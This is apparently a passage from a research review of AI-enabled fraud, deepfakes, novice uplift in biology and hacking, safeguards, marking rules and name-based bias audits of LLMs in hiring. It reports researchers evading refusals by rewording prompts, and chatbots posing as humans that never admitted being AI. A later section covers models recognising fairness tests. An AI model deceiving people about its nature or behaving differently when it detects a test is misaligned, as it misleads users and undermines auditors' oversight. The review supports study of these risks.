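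The NCSC sees incidents across many sectors, so its judgement carries more weight than a tally of news stories, but it gave no number. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that three weeks earlier experts had not yet observed more exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws. Both statements could be true, because if attackers who used to work by hand switched to AI tools, AI-assisted attacks would rise even if the total did not. The tools are also noisy, so defenders are more likely to notice them than a careful human intruder. A real increase seems likely, but its size is unknown.

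### Who is harmed

Older people lose the most money. The FBI breaks down its AI-related complaints by age:

| Complainants | Complaints mentioning AI | As a share of the group's complaints | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 or younger | 355 | 2.7% | $0.1 million | About $360 |
| 60 or older | 3,143 | 1.6% | $352 million | About $112,000 |
| All ages | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893 million | About $40,000 |

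People aged 60 or older filed 14% of the AI-related complaints but suffered 39% of the losses. Their share of losses from all online crime was similar, at 37%. Their complaints mention AI less often than other people's do. Fraudsters may use AI on them less, or older victims may be less likely to recognise it.

Financial losses are a poor measure of the harm to women and children. Marchal and colleagues found that most harassment cases involved sexual images made without consent, and that every target was female. Fake nude pictures of high-school students, made to bully them, were common. In the Grok images that AI Forensics examined, 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women.

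The Center for Countering Digital Hate found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample of 20,000 and estimated a total of about 23,000. Because the sample contained so few of these images, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 through chance alone, and judging age from a picture adds further error.

Figures for ethnic and religious minorities and for disabled people are much harder to find. Marchal and colleagues recorded hate as the goal in only 2 of their 249 pairings, but that label describes the offender's apparent goal and does not identify the victims. One of their harassment examples was a fake recording, made by high-school students, of a principal threatening Black students, and a count of its targets might list only the principal.

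## Experiments on misuse and on the safeguards against it

Experiments can estimate what a fraudster would have achieved without AI, which complaints and news reports cannot show. Researchers give similar people the same task, some with AI and some without, or send some people a human-written message and others a machine-written one. These experiments are somewhat less realistic than actual fraud because researchers cannot ethically steal from participants.

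### Fraudulent messages

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 101 volunteers to four groups and sent them phishing emails. The volunteers, mostly from universities, thought they had signed up for targeted marketing.

| Email received | Share who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, toned down to pass email filters | 12% |
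| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| AI with human corrections | 56% |

Similar studies a year earlier had found that AI needed human help to match the experts. With about 25 people in each group, the 54% figures could be off by 20 percentage points in either direction. The AI searched the web for each target and wrote a personal message, while the experts wrote one email for their whole group. Experts who researched every target might have done better, but it would have taken them far longer. The researchers estimate that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when the audience is large.

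In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found AI-written emails less suspicious than archived phishing emails, and the better personalised an AI email was, the less suspicious they found it. However, these findings are based on participants' ratings, and *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) asked people what they would do with messages they knew were simulated. The small 2024 trial is still useful because it recorded actual clicks.

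*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied romance scams, which take longer than one email. Every day for a week, 22 volunteers texted two partners they believed were people, but one was an LLM. Both partners followed an agenda based on scammers' playbooks, and on the last day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The LLM persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human persuaded 18% (about four).

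The human partners had only six hours of training, so professional scammers might have done better. The apps also differed, with the LLM recommending a productivity app and the human a puzzle game. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an LLM can keep up the deception for a week than that it outperforms a skilled fraudster. Even equal performance would matter because of how much labor this work can take. Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds, and found that 87% of the staff in one operation of about 300 people worked on finding victims and winning their trust by text.

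### Cloned voices, faces and videos

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service that costs as little as $5 a month. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking. Listeners accepted a clone as the real speaker about 80% of the time, although the typical listener confused two similar real voices in only 11% of trials. A separate group of 300 judged whether single clips were real or AI-generated, and identified 61% of the clones. The 80% figure is probably the better guide to a scam call, since nobody warns the victim to listen for AI.

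Training may not do much to help people detect fake speech. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to fake speech but did not improve their answers.

Studies disagree on how well people can detect AI-generated faces. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), 1,664 participants classified 85% of portraits correctly. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025), 110 participants scored 43%, worse than guessing. Both studies used portraits from ChatGPT, but Kramer and colleagues had it imitate the lighting and background of particular photographs, then adjusted the colour and blur to match. Many of Kim and Kim's participants relied on texture or a painted look, which such matching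 could hide. A fraudster can also choose the best of many images and edit it, so the 85% may overstate how often people would detect a fraudulent portrait.

Accuracy also fell with age in Kim and Kim's experiment. Among people using phones, it fell by 0.6 percentage points with each year of age, or about 24 points between the ages of 25 and 65. Among people using computers, it fell by about 9 points over the same age range.

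Two tests used video. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed students silent five-second clips of people speaking. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) used historical, film and nature scenes.

| Test | People | Fakes recognised as fake | Real items recognised as real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, voices | 300 | 61% | 67% |
| Kramer and colleagues, faces (model estimates) | 110 | 20% | 62% |
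| Shykula and colleagues, people speaking | About 118 | 53% | 76% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, scenes generated from text | 87 | 43% | 64% |

In each row, the percentage of fakes called fake should be compared with the percentage of real items called fake. Shykula and colleagues describe 53% as close to chance, but their students called only 24% of the real clips fake. Students who saw no difference would have called about 24% of the fakes fake too, so these students could partly tell them apart. They did no better than guessing on the clips that one generator, LTX 2.3, made by animating a real frame, catching just 25% of them. Kramer and colleagues' participants did worse than guessing, calling 38% of the real photographs fake but only 20% of the AI faces.

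### Novices with and without AI

Other trials measure uplift, the ability a tool gives an attacker beyond what they could do with a search engine and other public sources. In an early trial with 15 teams, the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between plans for biological attacks made with and without LLMs from summer 2023.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a laboratory experiment with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly gave each person either the internet alone or the internet plus leading LLMs, and let them work for eight weeks on tasks that model the steps of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the true effect of LLMs could be anything from a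 large reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling. The LLM group got further at nearly every intermediate step, and a later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated success rates about 1.4 times as high with LLMs, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

LLMs helped novices much more on biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of problems. Those using LLMs were about four times as accurate as those using only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible. However, the experts had no AI and at most 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The two studies are compatible if LLMs are better at supplying knowledge than at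 teaching hands-on skills.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a test by Amazon researchers and outside specialists of whether an unreleased model helps novices plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some novices used web search, some used the model, and some used search on the first day and the model on the second. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. They confirmed a material gain only for radiological weapons. The test covered written plans, which are easier to produce than weapons.

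The evidence on AI-assisted hacking has changed within a year. For RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 157 people, half of them using AI tools, attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, report that the AI group's advantage was not statistically significant and that almost nobody solved the harder challenges. They then tested AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, and concluded that by April 2026 AI had made hacking skills much more widely available, even to people without special expertise.

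One reason may be that novices used the earlier tools badly. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that beginners' poor prompts led to errors and failed tasks, and in Zhang and colleagues' study LLMs working alone often outscored the novices using them. Poor prompting matters less with an agent that needs less instruction, so the weak results from 2025 are a poor guide to the risk at the end of 2026.

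### Refusals and filters

Refusal training shows a model examples of harmful requests and rewards it for declining them. Separate filters check the user's prompt, the model's reply or both. Both safeguards work best when the harm is clear from the request itself. ChatGPT would not produce pictures of children for Kramer and colleagues, even though their experiment was harmless.

Fraud is harder to recognise because much of it looks like ordinary correspondence. Heiding and colleagues got past refusals by rewording their prompts and trying again, and the models never declined to research a target. Gressel and colleagues told models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to pose as a person, then repeatedly asked whether they were AI, and none disclosed that they were. Three widely used filters flagged none of the romance-scam conversations, in which a friendly stranger asks about someone's day.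 In biology, 90% of Zhang and colleagues' participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

These tests show that determined people can get past the safeguards, but not how many others give up. Hong and colleagues used models without the usual safety filters, so their trial cannot show this either. A better test would randomly assign novices to a filtered or unfiltered version of the same model and compare what they achieve.

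Filters can also protect the recipient. In Heiding and colleagues' tests, an LLM flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 genuine ones. The second result is weak evidence that false alarms are rare, because a filter that wrongly flags one genuine email in ten would still have a 15% chance of passing all 18.

### Monitoring, identity checks and staged release

Account monitoring involves looking for patterns across many conversations, such as one customer using the same life story in fifty online romances. This could catch fraud that looks innocent in any single message, though often only after the first victims have replied. Public evidence on how well it works comes mainly from AI companies' own selective reports on banned accounts.

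Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return and easier for investigators to find an offender. They also exclude people with good reasons to stay anonymous, and organised criminals can get around them by buying accounts, at prices more likely to deter a teenager than a syndicate. Gressel and colleagues' interviewees described paying $70 to $100 for dating or social media profiles, often ones set up with someone's identity documents.

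A developer can also limit who gets a model. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview from the public, citing a leap in hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. Epoch AI's review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but found it unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

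The head start lasted about two months, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone on 9 June. Its safeguards diverted some requests to a weaker model. By November Anthropic was offering one underlying model in two forms, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. Vetting lets defenders ask questions that a filter applied to everyone would block, but its value depends on how well Anthropic can tell defenders from attackers.

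### Marking AI-made content

People are unreliable judges of fakes, and detection software can be unreliable too. Shykula and colleagues took nine detectors trained on an older collection of face manipulations and tested them on new videos. They measured how often each detector rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, so guessing would score 50%. The best detector scored only 70%, and another scored 94% on a different set of face fakes but 50% on these videos.

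Marking avoids this guesswork by labelling content when the generator makes it. A watermark is a faint pattern in the picture or sound that software can recognise. The generator can instead attach a signed record of the file's origin, but a screenshot won't contain that record. Either method can show that a marked file is AI-made, but a missing mark proves little, because the file may come from a tool that doesn't add one.

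Labels can also backfire. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) cites a finding from the US standards agency NIST that people distrust even authentic content more when its record of origin is incomplete or marked as falsified than when it has no record.

The European Union's AI Act now requires companies that provide generators of synthetic text, images, sound or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form. According to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, while newer ones had to comply from August. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that the European Commission had proposed a deadline of February 2027 for the older generators, but negotiators brought it forward.

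### Removal duties and the EU bans

In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image published without consent, including an AI-made one, after a valid request from the person shown. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a process for these requests. The law helps victims who know about the image, but only after it has been published. In the Grok episode, X's limit on who could create images reduced the number of new images far faster than requests to remove individual ones could have.

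Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. According to the law firm Cooley, a provider breaks the ban if the system's purpose is to generate such material, or if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material without significant technical changes. The second test could apply to a general-purpose chatbot like Grok. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to generate such material.

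Systems already on the market are not exempt. However, the Act does not treat someone acting in a purely personal capacity as a deployer, so a pupil who makes a fake nude of a classmate falls under national criminal law. The ban and the marking deadline are only days old, so there is no evidence yet of their effect.

### Open-weight models and the case for openness

Filters, account records and identity checks depend on the developer's servers, so they do not affect someone who runs a downloaded copy of an open-weight model. Refusals are built into the model, but a user can weaken or remove them with further training. The user can also switch off a watermark that a separate program adds. Restricting a hosted model therefore mainly delays misuse, perhaps by the four to ten months by which open models trail closed ones.

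Openness has benefits, some of which appear in the video experiment. Shykula and colleagues could make test clips of official statements only with open models, because the commercial platform they used prohibited such clips. The platform's terms also barred them from training detectors on its videos. When they retrained the best detector on clips from an open model, HunyuanVideo 1.5, its score on videos from Google's closed Veo 3.1 rose from 77% to 96%. Retraining on clips from another open model made the detector slightly worse on average, so the method is not dependable yet, but it would have been impossible without open models.

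Outside researchers can also examine an open model's internal workings and repeat a test on the same version years later. A hospital can run one to screen its email without sending patients' details to another company. Openness also spreads power, whereas under Project Glasswing one company decided which organisations could defend themselves with its best model, and those it left out had to wait.

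Attackers benefit from the same files, as the NCSC noted in its warning about AI-assisted attacks. Much of the dispute is about uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a novice can do with a search engine and existing tools. If it adds little, restricting the model sacrifices the benefits of openness for little protection. If it adds a lot, releasing the weights is a mistake that nobody can undo, whereas a developer can relax a restriction later. This is a reason to run uplift trials before release, with the refusals removed, since attackers can remove them too.

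## Audits in which only the applicant's name changes

Experiments can also measure bias in consequential decisions. The usual design is the paired audit, which submits applications that are identical except for a signal of identity and compares the results. In the audits below, that signal is the applicant's name. Many report a callback gap, the percentage-point difference between the rates at which two groups advance to the next stage.

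### The human baseline

Employment statistics cannot show whether employers discriminate, because employers see things about applicants that researchers don't. To address this, researchers once sent pairs of trained actors, one Black and one white, to interview for the same jobs. But no two people match exactly, and the actors knew the purpose of the study, so they may have acted in ways that produced the result they expected.

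Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent résumés instead of actors, a method that researchers had previously used mainly in Britain. In 2001 and 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés. Most employers received two stronger résumés and two weaker ones, and in each pair one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The researchers took the names from Massachusetts birth records and asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped a few names, such as Maurice and Jerome, that are distinctively Black in the records but that many people did not recognise as such.

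Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names, a gap of 3.20 percentage points. The callback rate was therefore about 50% higher for white names. Because the researchers assigned names at random, differences in qualifications cannot explain the gap. A white name raised the callback rate about as much as eight extra years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the rate by 2.3 percentage points for applicants with white names, but only 0.5 for those with Black names.

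Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, sending more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies, with four pairs for each job. The companies contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days, and a Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the Black contact rate. The racial gaps varied little between the outside platforms that ran the companies' job sites, so screening software probably did not cause the differences between companies.

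Those differences were large. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women were equally likely to hear back on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women, so an average gap of zero can hide a lot of discrimination.

The method has weaknesses that also apply to audits of LLMs. It measures callbacks rather than job offers, and a distinctive name may suggest social class as well as race. Many Black Americans have names that would not stand out on a résumé, so the results may not apply to them.

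### Early audits of language models

Paired audits are much easier to run on an LLM than on a human recruiter. A recruiter who received the same résumé under eighty names would notice, but a model can judge each copy in a separate conversation, with no memory of the others.

Early results conflicted. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two résumé audits of the same version of ChatGPT. One found extensive racial and gender bias, while the other found neither but did find discrimination based on pregnancy and political affiliation.

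*Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) summarises the 2024 study that produced the most widely quoted early figure. The study added 80 different names to each of about 550 résumés and compared them with about 570 job descriptions in nine occupations. White names were favoured in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. Black men's names were never favoured over white men's.

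Wilson and Caliskan used three embedding models, which turn a text into a long list of numbers so that software can measure how similar two texts are. They counted the résumés closest to the job description as selected. Recruitment software may search a large pool of applicants this way, but the hotel owner who asks a chatbot for the best five is using a different process. To reflect the US population, Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that were about five and a half times as common in a large body of text as the Black men's names. Some of the preference could therefore be for common names in general.

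The 85.1% is the share of tests in which white names had a statistically significant lead, not the size of the disadvantage. That lead could be 30 places out of 50 or all 50. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reanalyzed the data to measure severity. For one of the models, they compared white and Black men in the top 50 candidates for each job and divided the lower selection rate by the higher. The ratio averaged 0.76 but ranged from 0.04 to 1. It fell below the four-fifths line in 55% of cases, and below an alternative line of two-thirds in 21%. Depending on the line chosen, the same data can support a claim that harm occurs most of the time or about a fifth of the time. The ratio also doesn't show which group was ahead, and chance alone will push it below 1, so some of these cases could arise without bias.

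In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a chatbot model, score about 361,000 fictitious résumés for entry-level jobs from 0 to 100. Compared with white men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. Black applicants as a whole scored only 0.07 points below white applicants because the women's advantage nearly cancelled out the men's disadvantage, so an audit of race alone would have missed most of these differences.

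A difference of a third of a point can decide whether an applicant near a cut-off passes. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would pass. Black men would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass than similar white men, and Black women 1.7 points more likely. The researchers later extended the audit to five models, according to VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). All five scored women higher, and most scored Black men lower.

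In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used the résumés and transcribed video interviews of 801 people who had applied to teach in a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each application by changing the name, pronouns and other clues to race and sex, then had eight models rate the candidates from 1 to 5. Women scored moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates generally scored higher than white ones.

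With GPT-3.5, this pattern held when the researchers reworded the prompt, removed the interviews, or told the model to follow EEOC guidelines on discrimination. It also held when they moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia, so the model was not simply matching teachers to a diverse student body. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* reports that a later version of the study covered 11 models and found similarly modest gaps.

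Other audits have also produced conflicting results. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with nameless copies and found that some models scored résumés with racially distinctive names lower than the nameless copies, while others scored them higher. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) lists one audit in which hiring emails favoured white over Hispanic applicants, and another in which hiring and salary recommendations favoured white women. These studies used different models, names, jobs and prompts, so comparing them cannot show which difference caused the conflicting results.

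### A reversal across model generations

Giving many models the same test can help narrow the possibilities. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) did this with 14 models from eight developers, following the design of Kline and colleagues. They created four pairs of fictitious candidates for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, or 24,024 pairs in all. Both candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model saw one candidate at a time and had to answer yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview.

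In most pairs both candidates got the same answer, so those pairs do not affect the gap. The evidence lies in the discordant pairs, in which one candidate got a yes and the other a no. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model in the audit from 2023, chose only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The callback gap is the difference between these counts, divided by the number of pairs:

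(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 510 ÷ 24,024 = 0.0212, or 2.12 percentage points.

McNemar's test shows whether luck could produce so uneven a split. If names had no effect, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss, and the 1,396 pairs should divide into roughly 698 each way. With *b* and *c* for the two counts, the test statistic is

(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*) = 509² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 186.

Subtracting 1 makes the test slightly more cautious. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so chance almost certainly doesn't explain a value of 186. The four pairs for each advertisement are not fully independent, but Gao and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they counted each advertisement as a single observation.

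In the table, a positive gap favours white names or men, and a negative gap favours Black names or women.

| Model | Share of yes answers | Only white candidate advanced | Only Black candidate advanced | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | −0.68 |
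| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 428 | 467 | −0.16 | −0.53 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 | −5.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | 786 | 881 | −0.40 | Not reported |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 404 | 571 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
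| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | 543 | 792 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −0.84 |

All 13 later models have a negative race gap. For four of them (GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-oss-120b, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude 3 Haiku), the gap is too small to distinguish from zero. The gaps for Gemini and Grok are statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but not after correcting for the number of models tested. The correction is sensible because 14 independent tests of unbiased models would have about an even chance of producing at least one false positive. The other seven clearly favour Black names.

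The gender results follow a similar pattern, with GPT-3.5-turbo the only model that significantly favoured men. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap, advancing roughly 22% of men and 28% of women. Its ratio of about 0.79 is just below the four-fifths rule's threshold. None of the race gaps is close to failing that rule, and even Llama-3.1-8B has a ratio of about 0.93.

Names may affect many decisions even when the gap between groups is small. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers to the two candidates in 2,803 pairs, more than one in nine, but the differences favored each group about equally often. Some may be random, since a model can answer the same prompt differently on different occasions, and others may be reactions to particular names. Either way, an applicant could lose an interview for no good reason while the group averages look fair.

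GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is almost the same as the 2.1 percentage points that Kline and colleagues found among human employers. Gao and colleagues compare it with a lower human figure, 1.6 points, which makes the model look worse than employers. The similarity to the 2.1-point gap is partly a coincidence, because the model said yes to 91% of candidates and the employers contacted only 24%. Relative to those rates, the employers' gap was much larger.

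The claim that bias reversed across generations rests on a single 2023 model. Gao and colleagues used only one prompt, which gave the company, job title, location and date but no description of the work. They required a one-word answer and switched off step-by-step reasoning in the OpenAI models that offer it. A manager who asks for a ranked list with reasons may get different results.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the change came from the later stages of training, when developers shape how a model behaves. In their view, developers first overcorrected the bias in the training text and then moved towards neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this pattern, going from +2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14. But GLM-5.1, one of the newest models in the audit, still favours Black names by 1.60 points. The two Llama models came out a few months apart and differ greatly in size, so the contrast between them may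 have little to do with time. A proper test would compare the same model before and after the later stages of training.

Even the starting point is in doubt, because other audits of GPT-3.5 found different biases:

| Audit | What GPT-3.5 did | Sex | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Scored fictitious résumés from 0 to 100 | Favoured women | Favoured white men over Black men, but Black women over both |
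| Gaebler and colleagues | Rated real teaching applications from 1 to 5 | Favoured women | Favoured Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates |
| Gao and colleagues | Answered yes or no to fictitious profiles | Favoured men | Favoured white candidates |

OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 several times, so the three audits may not have tested the same version. The choice of task may also have affected the results. Audits of other models disagree too. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten tests to ten leading models and found that the tests detect bias but rank the models differently.

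### Rating, deciding and ranking

Some of the disagreement could come from how the audits ask models to assess applicants. An earlier benchmark, in which models allocated charitable aid, found that the same models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. If the same happens in hiring, the choice of format could determine whether an audit finds bias for or against some minority applicants.

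Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for this reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage (deciding which patients hospital staff see first). They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5-397B and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each field, they took 12 applications and put 40 names on each in turn, five for each combination of sex and one of four racial or ethnic groups.

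The models rated individual applications from 1 to 5, gave individual applications a yes or no, and ranked applications in groups of four, with ties allowed. Some rankings used the same application under four names, which makes the test's purpose obvious. In others, Vohra and Ravikiran disguised the test by using applications of different quality. Across all the disguised rankings, each group's names appeared equally often on strong and weak applications and in each position on the list, so the group averages remained comparable.

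The audit made 36 comparisons, all planned before the main data were collected. They covered three fields, three formats and four pairs of groups (Black, Hispanic and Asian names, each against white names, and women against men). None showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of candidates, and the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

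In the lending ratings, Black names scored 0.045 points higher than white names on the five-point scale. In hiring, they scored 0.047 points higher, about half their advantage in the charity benchmark. A small advantage may well exist, because both differences would have been significant in an uncorrected test and four of the five models rated Black names higher in hiring. Qwen3.5-397B, which Gao and colleagues had found to favour Black names, also rated them higher here, though not significantly.

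### What the null result rules out

A study can find no effect because none exists or because its measurements are too crude to detect one. Vohra and Ravikiran used two methods to distinguish between these explanations.

First, they added an artificial bias of known size to the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis would recover it.

| Size planted | Size recovered | Plausible range |
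|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis reliably detected the two larger disparities. Its estimates for the two smaller ones were close, but the ranges include zero. The analysis could therefore have missed a real bias of that size, which is a problem because the effects in dispute are small.

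The second method was an equivalence test. An ordinary test assumes that there is no effect and looks for evidence of one, whereas an equivalence test assumes that the effect is at least as large as some margin and looks for evidence that it is smaller. Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from the charity benchmark. They used 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 places for rankings, the latter being the largest ranking penalty reported in that benchmark.

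For hiring ratings, the data ruled out a difference between Black and white names of more than 0.084 points, just inside the margin. For hiring rankings, the original data ruled out only differences above 0.174 places, which was outside the margin. The researchers collected 12,000 more ranked applications and lowered the bound to 0.052 places, inside the margin. They disclose that they decided to collect more data after seeing the first result, which makes this somewhat weaker evidence than a test planned from the start.

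The study sets no such bound for rankings in lending and triage. The smallest effects it could reliably detect were 0.132 places in lending and 0.232 in triage, about two and three and a half times the penalty published in the charity benchmark, so a penalty of that size could exist in either field. The study also allowed ties, while earlier ranking audits forced models to put identical applications in order, which may explain part of the reversal in those audits. With only 12 applications in each field, the results may not extend to very different applicants.

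### The order of the list

Position on the list mattered at least as much in these rankings as any demographic difference. The application listed first gained 0.11 places on average, equivalent to moving up one place in every nine rankings. This effect was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, but the estimates are too uncertain to say that position matters more.

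A preference for résumés near the top of the list could also lead to group bias. If the hotel owner pastes in sixty résumés in alphabetical order, applicants from communities where surnames beginning with A or B are common would benefit. An audit that shuffles the order would not detect this, because shuffling removes the link between an applicant's name and their place on the list.

Vohra and Ravikiran found another error in their own work. One rewording of the instructions appeared to lower the ratings of Black names by 0.32 points, but in that part of the study a scheduling error had put Black names on weaker applications. Those applications averaged 2.96 under the original wording, while the ones with white names averaged 3.39. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points. Even a small pairing error can create an apparent bias much larger than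 the one under study.

### Models that recognise the test

Bertrand and Mullainathan used paper résumés partly because human actors posing as applicants would know what the study was for. In an audit of an LLM, the model being tested may recognize the study's purpose, because its training text includes discrimination research and four identical résumés under four ethnically distinctive names are an obvious clue.

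Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models their earlier requests and asked what the purpose had been. The models described 89% of the obvious rankings as tests of fairness or bias, and they had declared a tie in all of them. These ties do not establish that the models were hiding a preference, because the models also declared a tie every time the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and described those requests as fairness tests just as often. A tie is a reasonable answer when applications are otherwise identical, so the obvious rankings cannot show whether recognising the test changed the outcome.

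Disguise helped, though how much depends on how the researchers measured recognition:

| Request | Called a fairness test when the model answered freely | Called a fairness test when it chose from a list |
|---|---|---|
| Same application, names from four groups | 89% | 100% |
| Same application, different hobby or neighbourhood | 89% | 100% |
| Different applications, names from four groups | 2% | 70% |
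| Different applications, names from one group | 5% | 74% |

The last row had no demographic contrast to detect, so the 74% is a false alarm. Including a test of fairness in the list of possible purposes seems to have suggested the answer. Free answers probably better reflect what the models noticed, although a model may not mention a suspicion. Free answers never described a request with a single application as a fairness test, which is somewhat reassuring about audits like the one by Gao and colleagues.

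*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found similar measurement problems in many kinds of tests. Researchers measure how well models recognize tests by comparing test conversations with ordinary ones, and which model appeared most aware could depend on which model had generated the ordinary conversations. A question that worked well for one model could do little better than guessing on another.

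A model's ability to detect a test matters only if detection changes its behavior. In the charity benchmark, the ranking penalty for Asian names was 0.050 places when the comparison was obvious and 0.075 when it was disguised, as one would expect if models showed less bias when they detected a test. This is weak evidence, since the two kinds of prompt also differed in other ways. But an auditor who uses only obvious pairs cannot rule out the possibility, and disguising the pairs requires more applications and a more complicated analysis.

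### From a tested model to a system in use

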